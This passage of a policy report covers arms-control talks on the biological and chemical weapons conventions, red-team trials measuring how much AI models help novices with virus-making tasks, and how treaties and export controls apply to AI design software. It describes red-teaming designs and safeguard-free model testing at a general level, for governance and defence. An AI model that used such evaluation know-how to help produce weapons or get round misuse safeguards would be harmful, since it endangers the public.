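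Delegations also disagree about whether experts should declare conflicts of interest. This is a concern for AI because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them. Canada said such declarations are routine in science. France argued that declarations would help keep the experts independent and keep national politics out of their discussions.

Russia saw no need for a separate paragraph. It said that national practices vary, that the government appointing an expert is responsible for checking, and that others could use groundless accusations to block the experts' work. Cuba added that nobody could verify the declarations. The chair, who has to make such a declaration himself before he can become an ambassador, repeatedly asked what would happen if an expert lied and whether to blame the expert or the country.

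Several delegations proposed ways to handle experts' declarations of conflicts of interest. France suggested that experts submit the declaration before their appointment, so that governments could examine it. The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who gave false information. India would make declarations voluntary, which would reduce the risk of political attacks but also excuse the people with the most to hide. The French proposal seems the most useful, because a conflict is easier to deal with before an expert has helped to write a report. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, noted in CBW Events that a scientist who makes a false declaration can lose future work, so a declaration rule would have some force even without a formal penalty.

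### The price of a science body

The 2022 Review Conference asked for both the science body and a mechanism to help members cooperate on peaceful biology under Article X. Some delegations insist that the two have equal standing, and the drafters have put paragraphs in the same order in both texts. This pairing gives countries that care most about access to technology a reason to accept a body that looks for threats, but it also means that a dispute over cooperation can delay the science body.

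One dispute is over who may donate to the cooperation mechanism's proposed fund. India said delegations had first planned to finance it from members' dues and later switched to voluntary contributions. Most want to accept donations from outside the membership, including from the European Union, which is not a state party, but the United States objected. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. The chair tried to settle the part about members' contributions first, but Niger refused to agree to it until the part about other donors was settled.

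The other dispute is about export controls. Iran, China, Cuba and Belarus want the text to state that national rules on transfers must be consistent with Article X in particular. The United States, France, Germany and Japan want it to refer to the convention as a whole, because singling out one article would make the others seem less important. The United States also proposed a paragraph recognising that national controls help prevent the spread of biological weapons. India, which led the talks on this subject with Norway, said the space for a compromise was "very slim".

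### What is at stake in December

The BWC Working Group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Meeting of States Parties for 14 to 16 December. Adopting the group's report would not itself create the science body, because governments would still have to decide what to do with the report at the Review Conference in 2027, or at an earlier special conference if members ask for one.

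They will also have to settle how to draw up the first list of experts. The chair of the science body is supposed to do this before the Review Conference adopts the list, but there can be no chair until the conference has created the body. A one-off arrangement for the first round would solve this. Without one, the start could be badly delayed. Meyer warned in August that some decisions might have to wait for the following Review Conference, in 2032, unless the group found a way for the 2027 conference to carry them out at once.

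Bencini, who was leaving Geneva, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and members would be back where they were in 2021, before they had agreed to negotiate. Bencini helped create the process and has an interest in its success, but Guthrie, an outside observer, is also worried. Guthrie finds it hard to see what the 2027 conference could achieve after a failure, because many governments would not want to spend another four years on talks that might lead nowhere.

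The Review Conference could in theory take up the unfinished text, but it would have many other subjects to cover, and the governments that had failed to agree in December would have only a few months to change their minds.

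## What can red-team exercises tell diplomats about AI?

Diplomats can learn from red-team exercises how much a particular AI model helps particular people with a particular task, but not yet how likely an attack is. In the largest laboratory trial so far, held in the summer of 2025, beginners rarely completed a series of virus-making tasks, and those with AI did about as badly as those with only the internet. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and the models it tested are now old. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, has since decided to treat its best models as able to help people make known weapons, largely because of its own tests. No body of either treaty appears to have run its own red-team exercise on an AI model.

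In a red-team exercise, friendly experts try to misuse or defeat a system in order to learn what an adversary could do. People use the term loosely for at least four exercise designs, which measure different things.

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A developer tries to misuse its own tool | Whether the tool can produce something dangerous | Whether an outsider could get the same result and use it |
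| Experts probe a model before release | How good its advice looks to a specialist | Whether someone with less training could follow the advice |
| Researchers randomly give or deny novices AI help | Uplift, the difference the AI makes | What experts, or newer models, could do |
| Officials play through a scenario around a table | How people and institutions would respond | What the AI can do, since the organisers write that into the script |

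### Developers testing their own models

The company behind the 2021 Spiez experiment tested its own tool by using it to look for poisons. AI developers now run such tests routinely, usually by giving a model technical tasks and scoring its answers automatically. *Section 2*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report about its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives some of the scores. On long written tasks in virology, several models scored between 0.79 and 1.00. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses questions written by experts, they scored between 0.40 and 0.57, with Mythos Preview at the top. Another test measured how well Mythos Preview could work out what biological sequences do. On average it beat three-quarters of a group of leading US specialists, but did not consistently match the top tenth.

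Tests like these are cheap, and a developer can repeat them on every new model to track the trend. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have brought it out. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's tests on a later model, describes, for example, a design task in which people had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of software tools and a text allowance worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources, and a well-funded attacker could spend more than $50 on the model.

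### What experts found in Claude

According to the same critique, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make, obtain and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could let a well-resourced team design and use a new weapon without the rare specialists this would otherwise require. For the treaties, CB-1 mainly concerns small groups, while CB-2 has more to do with states.

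Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, an earlier Claude model, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. According to the outside critique, the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 included poor strategic judgement, technical advice that was too confident or not confident enough, and a lack of expert-level ideas.

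The company had found the question harder in June, when it called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a repost of that month's system card. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic again found CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, this time in Claude Opus 5. In August the policy changes listed in its *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A diplomat comparing the June and September verdicts should therefore check whether both used the same threshold.

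In the CB-1 finding, to "treat" a model as having a capability means deciding that it needs safeguards, which a cautious company might do before it has proof. The finding does not mean that Anthropic has watched people with basic training make a weapon, a test nobody could ethically run. Nor should the finding be dismissed as publicity, because the safeguards obstruct some customers' work, and a company would not normally choose to get in the way of paying customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose biological research is obstructed can apply to a special verification programme.

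A more serious weakness is the small number of experts. The outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they noted that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten people, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. In April, according to *Section 2*, two experts had done the chemical red-teaming. Two or three specialists can easily share a blind spot, especially if they trained in the same field or country. Their judgement is also hard to reproduce because it depends partly on what they thought to ask.

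The reviewers also worried that Anthropic had reported no outside check of its chemical and biological findings on Mythos 5.1, although it had given outsiders a nearly finished version to test for other risks. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) named Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators, but only for testing in general.

Governments have also done some of this work. Anthropic lists red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, among its biological tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A government can bring in people who know about real weapons programmes, which most companies can't. Its involvement makes the result more credible to the US and its allies, though perhaps less so to Russia or Iran.

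### The largest laboratory trial

An expert can judge whether a model's advice is correct, but researchers have to compare beginners who have the advice with beginners who don't to find out whether it helps them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

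Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus, which laboratories commonly use to carry genes, stood in for a dangerous one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards.

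Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

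### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

So few people finished that luck in a handful of cases could decide the result. One more success with AI would have made the two groups almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The observed ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

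Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates. They assumed that about 19 per cent of people would finish with the internet and 40 per cent with AI, and 153 participants would have been enough to detect that gap. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85 per cent that the true effect was positive. They did this analysis after the trial, when researchers have more freedom to choose a method, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Other results also suggest that AI helped. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task,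 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner.

AI models from mid-2025 probably gave beginners a modest benefit in the laboratory, and a very large one was unlikely. How much this matters also depends on how many beginners would succeed without AI. For the core sequence alone, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.32 times the rate with only the internet. If 66 out of 1,000 beginners would finish with only the internet, about 87 would finish with AI. Most would still fail, even in a fully equipped laboratory that someone else had paid for. The trial did not ask participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project.

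### Why the trial is out of date

The trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

There is some evidence that one obstacle has become smaller. Participants struggled with the DNA task partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory-automation tasks. A beginner with such an agent might get past the point where many people in the trial got stuck, but nobody has repeated the trial with 2026 models.

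Trials on paper or on a computer are much quicker than laboratory trials and usually show larger effects. In an early, widely quoted trial published by RAND in January 2024, teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. That result is now out of date because the models were far weaker than today's.

A more recent study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on computer-based work. According to the September review, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. An improvement this large can still leave most answers wrong. For example, if the internet group had got 5 per cent of the answers right, the AI group would have got about 21 per cent.

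Anthropic's planning trial in virology shows how quickly models are changing. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent (*Section 2*). People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Opus 4.6, a model only a few months older. The improvement is large, but a single critical failure could ruin an experiment.

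Specialists disagree about how much these gains on paper matter. The September review cites an analysis arguing that people exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from text. If so, a better plan would bring a beginner much closer to a weapon. The laboratory trial produced evidence for both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but far fewer people than expected completed the whole core sequence. The next large trial could settle much of this argument if it used current models and either enough people or easier tasks that more of them could finish.

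Smaller trials can't settle whether AI helps people develop biological weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that was too small to give statistically significant results. Its participants had never worked in a biology laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a human trial for only one, Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with the internet alone or with a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

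In November 2026, another developer reported a small trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested whether Beam, the developer's new model, helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, a rival model, did. The trial covered only one virus and found no statistically significant difference. The choice of comparison matters more than the result. A company deciding whether to release a model may reasonably compare it with the models people already have. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the help available to an attacker keeps growing. Diplomats would learn more from a comparison with the internet alone, a baseline that stays roughly the same across trials.

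### Exercises for officials

In a tabletop exercise, officials receive a scenario and decide what to do as the organisers reveal more of it. For example, 20 delegates to the OPCW might play one in which a cloud laboratory receives a strange order from a customer in another country, who planned it with an AI model from a third. The organisers would record who calls whom and how long it takes. After an hour, the players might discover that the laboratory's government can't legally share the customer's name and that nobody has asked the AI company to keep its records. The exercise would teach them about their own procedures, but it wouldn't test whether the AI could really have planned the order.

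The public record contains few AI exercises connected with either treaty. The 2024 simulation in Trieste came closest to a tabletop exercise for the BWC, but its players were scientists, not delegates responding to a threat. The Spiez experiment tested an AI tool, but for a conference outside both treaties. The VERTIC and King's College London study of imaginary weapons programmes didn't involve testing an AI tool.

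Other governments have discussed doing more. In June 2025 Canada and Wilton Park, a British conference centre, held a three-day workshop for the Global Partnership, a G7-led group of 31 members that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) reports that participants favoured scenario exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. They suggested starting with how these weapons might spread in the next five to ten years, and adapting the scenarios to different regions. They also wanted the Global Partnership to sponsor side events on new technology at treaty meetings. An exercise would suit such an event because delegates could try out ideas without committing their governments.

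### What the OPCW's AI group proposed

The "targeted exercises" on automated laboratories that the AI group recommended to the OPCW could produce new evidence, as could its idea of "red-flag" evaluations by the companies that make chemistry software.

The OPCW group thought its proposed list of vendors could help staff plan exercises that combined chemical design tools with remote laboratories, but it did not specify how the exercises should work. In one simple version, OPCW staff could ask 40 chemists to plan the synthesis of a harmless molecule that is hard to make, and give half of them an AI planning tool. A laboratory would then test the plans. The staff would learn how much time the tool saved and how many of its suggestions failed, and they could publish everything. They could repeat the exercise with people who had less training to see whether the tool helped them more or less.

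A company runs a red-flag evaluation before it releases a model. It first decides which few abilities would be most dangerous if misused. It then tests the model for those abilities and sets a level at which it would add safeguards, restrict access or hold back the release. For software that plans chemical syntheses, a good test would use harmless molecules that are about as hard to make as dangerous ones, so that the testing would not produce a collection of recipes for the dangerous ones.

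The timing matters because many developers publish their models for anyone to download. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, point out that nobody can recall such a model or add safeguards to the copies. They cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5 per cent had any safeguards against misuse. Many of the developers are academics with little money for testing. Hanke and colleagues would therefore hold the first review earlier, when a scientist applies for funding, because the purpose of a specialised model is usually clear before anyone builds it. That would work less well for general chatbots, which may develop dangerous abilities that nobody planned.

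### How to prove a danger without teaching it

A company might tell the OPCW's Executive Council that its model can guide a trained chemist to a new nerve agent. To convince the chemists on the delegations, the company would have to show them the molecule, the method and some evidence that both work, which would also give the recipe to 41 governments. If it presented only a slide saying that the model had crossed a threshold, the recipe would stay secret, but some 190 states would have to take the company's word for it.

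Diplomats have reasons to hesitate before trusting the results of red-team exercises. A company may play down a danger in order to release a product, or exaggerate it to make the product seem powerful. If a government institute did the testing, rival governments may suspect that it wants an excuse to restrict their access to technology. In computer security, the usual answer is to invite outsiders to look for weaknesses in the open, but participants at the Wilton Park workshop thought that public "hackathons" were unsuitable for biological and chemical weapons because the search could itself create new risks.

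The most common remedy is to withhold detail. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* includes a section on what the company redacts. Redaction protects the most dangerous facts, but readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contains dangerous instructions or a weakness in the argument. Hong and colleagues largely avoided this problem by designing their trial around a stand-in virus. They could publish their methods, success rates and failures in detail after an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security had weighed the risks and approved publication. The board was not completely independent, since two funders each had a seat on it, one of them an industry body whose members include the three companies that made the models. Even so, sceptical delegations can check the calculations themselves.

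Researchers can also publish a weakness more easily once someone has fixed it. According to Hanke and colleagues, researchers who red-teamed the software for checking DNA orders reported the gap together with evidence that a patch could close it.

**Tiered access** gives different people different amounts of information. Companies already do this with the models themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Only Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and other risky subjects, is available for general use. Test results could work the same way, with a summary for every member of the treaty and the full data for a few experts. If the company or its government chooses the experts, it will probably leave out Russia and Iran, whose agreement the BWC needs for any decision. If every government may send someone, almost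 as many people will see the full data as the summary.

Independent replication offers the strongest evidence, because members no longer have to trust a single source. Three institutes in countries that distrust each other could run the same test on the same model and publish only their scores, keeping the dangerous answers private. If the American, Chinese and Swiss institutes all found a large uplift, few delegations could call it propaganda. The main difficulties are that a laboratory trial takes months, during which the model may go out of date, and that a company would have to let foreign institutes test a version without safeguards, which it might well refuse to do.

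A cheaper option would be to let outsiders check the existing evidence. The critics of the Mythos 5.1 tests recommend that, at a minimum, an outside assessor see all the unpublished data, ask the company follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cite the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example to follow. Such a review would catch careless reasoning and selective reporting, but not flaws in how the company ran the tests.

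Closed briefings are the quickest remedy. Experts can answer questions that they would avoid in public, and diplomats can find out whether a reported danger deserves more of their time. The OPCW is better prepared for this than the BWC, since its staff already handle confidential information from governments and companies. But a delegate from a small mission may have no chemist or biologist to consult, and can't send the slides home for one to examine. Delegates also can't quote the briefing in a negotiation, so a government that wants to reject its conclusions can ask to see the evidence.

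## Does the chemical weapons ban reach software?

The CWC bans member governments from using software to develop chemical weapons, and they must make the same conduct a crime for people and companies under their jurisdiction. The treaty does not ban software itself, because a design program or a file of molecular structures falls outside its definition of a chemical weapon. The law is least clear about a developer who publishes a general tool that somebody else misuses.

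In practice, detection is a bigger problem than legality, because OPCW inspectors monitor chemicals and chemical plants and have no routine way to see design work on a computer. Export controls cover some software and technical information but probably exempt much of what AI design tools produce.

### Why a file of molecules is not a weapon

Article II of the CWC covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices, and equipment for using those munitions. These are all physical things, and a file contains none of them. The same article defines the "production" of a chemical as its formation through chemical reaction, so a computer that lists molecules hasn't produced them.

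The equipment clause comes closest to covering software. A program written only to aim or release a particular chemical shell might count as part of the equipment for firing it. A drug-design program would not, because it isn't designed for use with munitions.

A good reason not to stretch the definition is that everyone with a file of toxic structures would then possess a chemical weapon, and governments would have to declare and destroy the files. Poison centres, pesticide companies and makers of gas detectors need such files for their ordinary work.

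Any limit on software must therefore come from the acts that Article I forbids, the most important of which is to "develop" a chemical weapon. The treaty doesn't define the word, but it lists developing separately from producing, so developing must include something that happens before production, such as choosing a molecule for a weapon. Research is not on the list of forbidden acts and appears among the permitted purposes. Lawyers can disagree about when research becomes development, and CWC members appear never to have settled this for work done entirely on a computer.

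### One file in four hands

A file might list 300 chemical structures that a design program predicts to be extremely toxic but that nobody has made. How the chemical weapons treaty applies depends on who has the file and what they want it for.

**A state weapons programme** is the clearest case. If its scientists use the file to choose a nerve agent for artillery shells, they are developing a chemical weapon in the ordinary sense of "developing", which Article I forbids even before anyone buys an ingredient. Training troops to fire the new agent would count as military preparations, which Article I forbids separately.

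The government would probably deny that the work was for weapons. It could claim to be preparing detectors and antidotes, which the treaty permits, and the file would look the same. An inspector can check whether the amount of a chemical in a tank fits its stated purpose, but there is no expected number of structures for an antidote programme against which to check a file of 300. Other governments would have to judge from the circumstances, such as who ordered the work and whether the results went to makers of gas masks or makers of shells. OPCW staff would run a similar search themselves if they took up the AI group's proposal to map unknown agents.

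The CWC binds only governments, so a terrorist can't break it. Article VII closes most of this gap by requiring each member to make it a crime for people and companies to do anything the treaty forbids governments to do. The law must also cover the country's citizens abroad, so prosecutors at home can still charge a citizen who sends designs to a laboratory in another country.

Someone who picks a molecule from the file to kill people with is developing a weapon. Many countries could also charge that person with attempt, conspiracy or preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, and possessing the file is weak evidence of it. Countries differ in how early in a plot their criminal law applies, and some CWC members still have not passed all the laws that Article VII requires.

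A company testing its own tool is in a much better legal position. The company at the 2021 Spiez conference ran its search to find out whether its software was dangerous, which is research for a permitted purpose. That would change if the company sold the resulting file to a customer it knew wanted a weapon. Article I forbids governments to help anyone break the ban, and Article VII extends this prohibition to companies.

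The case is harder if the company makes a tiny amount of one molecule to check the prediction. Strict limits apply if the molecule is on Schedule 1. If it is new and not on any list, a small safety test would probably be lawful, and the OPCW would not learn of it from any declaration.

**A developer who publishes a general model** has put a chemistry program online for thousands of users, and one of them generates the file and plans an attack. The developer doesn't have the file. Whether the developer has "assisted" the attacker is the most disputed of the four questions.

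Article I forbids assistance "in any way". Read broadly, this covers any real contribution, including software offered as a free download. On a narrower reading, help counts as assistance only if the helper knows roughly what the other person is doing. The general law on state responsibility supports the narrower reading, since a state that helps another break the law is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. The narrower reading also seems better because the broad one would apply to publishers of chemistry textbooks.

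Even under the narrower reading, it is unclear whether the treaty covers a developer who publishes a model after its own tests show that the model can guide a trained chemist through making a nerve agent. Such a developer knows about the danger but not about any particular attacker. National law can be more exact. US federal law, for example, makes it a crime to distribute information on making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that somebody use it for a violent federal crime, or to give such information to a person known to have that intent. A developer who was only careless would probably not be guilty of either offence.

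### How the biological convention differs

The BWC would apply similarly in most of these cases. Its ban also starts at development and depends on purpose, and a genetic sequence on a computer is neither a biological agent nor a toxin. But the BWC has no separate clause on military preparations.

The BWC's rule against helping others is worded more narrowly than the CWC's. The CWC forbids members to assist "anyone", while Article III of the BWC names states, groups of states and international organisations. BWC members have reduced this difference by agreeing at Review Conferences that the article covers recipients at every level, including sub-national ones.

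Article IV of the BWC goes further in one respect by requiring members to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons. A government can hardly prevent misuse of a design tool if it only prosecutes people afterwards. But each member decides which measures are necessary.

### What inspectors can't see

Routine inspections under the CWC are based on declarations, and designing a molecule on a computer involves no chemical to declare. A new molecule will usually not be on the treaty's lists of chemicals, and cloud laboratories work with amounts far below those at which most chemical plants must be declared. Someone could therefore design a new molecule on a computer and order it from a cloud laboratory without triggering a declaration or a routine inspection.

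Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, which could include a software company or a cloud laboratory. But the requesting government must first know where to look, and no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

The OPCW can't fill the gap by regulating AI, because its treaty gives it no mandate to license a model or order a software company to keep records. The OPCW AI group accepted this limit but thought the organisation could contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse in chemistry. It also noted that controls within digital systems, such as login checks and records of each job, may become more relevant as remote laboratories develop. The companies that own the systems would have to run those controls, and only governments could require them to do so.

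Part of this problem predates AI, since inspectors never monitored chemists working out new poisons on paper. AI tools let more people do such work and do it faster.

### How slowly the lists change

On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. They used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. No Novichok was on the Schedules at the time.

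In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1, and Russia put forward a list of its own. The CWC Conference adopted two sets of additions on 27 November 2019, the first chemicals that members had added since agreeing the treaty. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack, even though several governments already knew about the agents and the attack had made headlines around the world. By comparison, the program in the 2021 Spiez experiment listed its candidates in hours.

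The comparison makes the lists look worse than they are. Most of the 2019 entries describe whole families of chemicals, so a new design that fits one of these families is already listed, even if nobody has made it. The attack was illegal despite the delay, because the ban never depended on the lists. During the delay, however, members had no duty to declare such agents and faced no routine inspections for them.

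Faster listing would also have a drawback, because the Schedules are public. Adding a poison that AI had discovered would reveal which structure was worth making. Governments might reasonably prefer to keep some entries broad, or to warn laboratories and customs officers privately first.

### Export controls on software and technology

Export controls are the main rules in this field that explicitly list software. Forty-two countries and the EU coordinate theirs through the Australia Group, an informal group that grew out of a meeting in Brussels in June 1985. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 15 countries and the European Commission met there to compare their controls, which were uneven and easy to evade. Participants agree on common control lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

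The group's lists cover "technology", meaning specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and some "software". In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a paper for an EU-backed network of research institutes, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) examined how these rules apply to AI-assisted laboratories. They found that the lists include software for certain toxic gas monitors and for machines that assemble DNA, but not the software that runs a cloud laboratory. Some countries might also control programs that design molecules or predict the structure of proteins.

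A customer who uses a cloud laboratory in another country could need a licence at several points, or at none.

| Stage | What crosses the border | When a licence might be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the order | Instructions, and sometimes samples | If the samples are on a control list; instructions alone are unlikely to qualify |
| Running the experiment | Early results and revised instructions | If they count as controlled technical data |
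| Returning the results | Data, analysis and sometimes products | If the products are listed or the data are controlled |

Two exemptions put much of this outside the rules. One is for information "in the public domain", which would generally include a model that anyone can download. The other is for "basic scientific research". Brockmann and colleagues note that an improved molecular structure or DNA sequence is usually an early research result, so it could be exempt. The exemptions protect ordinary science, since without them a chemist might need a licence to email a colleague abroad. But they cover the most work at the design stage, where AI tools are most useful.

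Export controls are also hard to apply to software that customers use online. Emailing a controlled program to another country is an export in the usual sense. With most cloud laboratories, however, the program stays on the company's server and the customer uses it through a web page. Governments disagree about whether this counts as an export. WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025) describes the same disagreement over surveillance software.

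Governments also have "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned, that it may be going to a weapons programme. In principle these cover new molecules and new software. But they only work if the exporter or the authorities know where the item may be going, and a start-up with no compliance staff is unlikely to find that out on its own.

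A more basic limit of export controls, unrelated to AI, is that they apply only when something crosses a border. A person who uses a cloud laboratory in the same country exports nothing, so only domestic law can cover that use.

The Australia Group has discussed AI for at least three years without announcing a control aimed at it. Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024) reports that members discussed AI and automation in June 2024. At the next plenary, in Sydney in July 2025, participants discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement (Australia Group (2025)). They also added items to the group's export control lists, but the statement does not connect any of them with AI. The chair used almost the same words about AI after the June 2026 meeting in Paris, where participants again updated the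 lists (Australia Group (2026)).

The group may have good reasons to wait, since participants would have to agree on a rule that separates dangerous design software from the thousands of programs that chemists use every day. But they could clarify how existing rules apply to online software without adding anything to a list. Even a clear rule would not cover some laboratories. Brockmann and colleagues report that companies set up the first cloud laboratories in the United States and the United Kingdom, then in China, Canada and Singapore. China and Singapore are not members of the group, although Singapore took part in a session for non-members in 2025.

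### Is there a gap in the law?

Some specialists think existing law is broadly sufficient, mainly because the CWC bans any poison intended for attack, however it was designed. Ghionis, Hutton and colleagues (2023), in *AI-anxieties in the chemical and biological weapons prohibition regimes*, argue that many worries about AI resemble those about earlier technologies. They would amend and strengthen existing arrangements rather than create an entirely new system.

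Supporters of this view can also argue that governments don't need to monitor every design, because they have chances to stop an attack after the design stage. Brockmann and colleagues expect a cloud laboratory to help mainly with development and testing, because an attacker would still have to produce the agent in quantity and turn it into a weapon. They think it highly unlikely that anyone could use such a laboratory to produce agents on a military scale without detection.

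Others reply that even if the treaty's text has no gap, the ban has one in practice because nobody can monitor the design stage. In *A Critical Juncture*, Vestergaard (2025) warns that AI and related technologies could help people evade detection systems, mislead inspectors or find new routes to a weapon. In *From Sarin to Software*, Khan (2025) argues that huge numbers of possible new agents add to the uncertainty that undeclared stockpiles already cause. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, told the 2024 Berlin conference that the treaty's implementation "must be adapted" to new science, including AI, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*. He was talking about how members apply the treaty, which they could adapt without changing its text.

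The first view is right about the law in most cases, but it is weakest for developers who publish general models, because the treaty text is unclear about them. The second view is right about detection, though the gap is most serious for small quantities of new poisons. A military programme needs factories, storage and munitions, which leave traces long after the design stage. But an assassin needs very little material, and Brockmann and colleagues accept that a customer might hide small amounts among a laboratory's other products.

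### What could close it

CWC members could agree on an interpretation without changing the treaty. The 2028 Review Conference might declare that designing a toxic chemical for a prohibited purpose is "development", whatever tool the designer uses. The CWC Conference set a precedent in December 2021, when it adopted an understanding that police use of aerosolized drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the treaty's exception for law enforcement. Russia objected, but the Conference was able to adopt the understanding by vote.

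A statement like this would cost almost nothing and would help national prosecutors and judges. It would have to allow defensive work, and it would not help detect violators. Its supporters should make sure they have the votes before proposing it, because a defeat might suggest that members think the treaty doesn't cover design.

**Vendor checks** would apply earlier, when someone asks for a dangerous design or experiment. The AI group has suggested identity checks and blocks on certain requests, which would probably stop some careless or poorly prepared people. Brockmann and colleagues think identity checks would usually be a greater obstacle for a terrorist than for a state, which could make requests through a real university. AI is also making identities easier to fake. Vestergaard cites a report by Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, which found that digital forgeries rose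 by 244 per cent in 2024. Entrust benefits if the problem looks serious, but vendors would still be unwise to rely on a scanned passport.

Brockmann and colleagues similarly find few indicators of misuse that a laboratory could use when a customer is working on new agents rather than listed ones. This is a serious objection to the AI group's proposed list, because the Schedules do not cover new agents. Records may be more useful after a crime, because an automated laboratory logs every instruction and result, and investigators could use these logs to reconstruct what a customer did. Proving intent would still be difficult if no human at the laboratory had discussed the work with the customer.

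**National licensing** is the most promising remedy, because governments have powers that the OPCW lacks. A government could require cloud laboratories to register, check their customers, keep records and report suspicious orders, including domestic ones. CWC members would need no new treaty, because they must already prevent people on their territory from making toxic chemicals for prohibited purposes. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds all states, also requires effective controls to keep chemical weapons from terrorists. The resolution covers technology for designing weapons only if a treaty, an export arrangement or a national list already covers it, so governments would have to update their own lists first.

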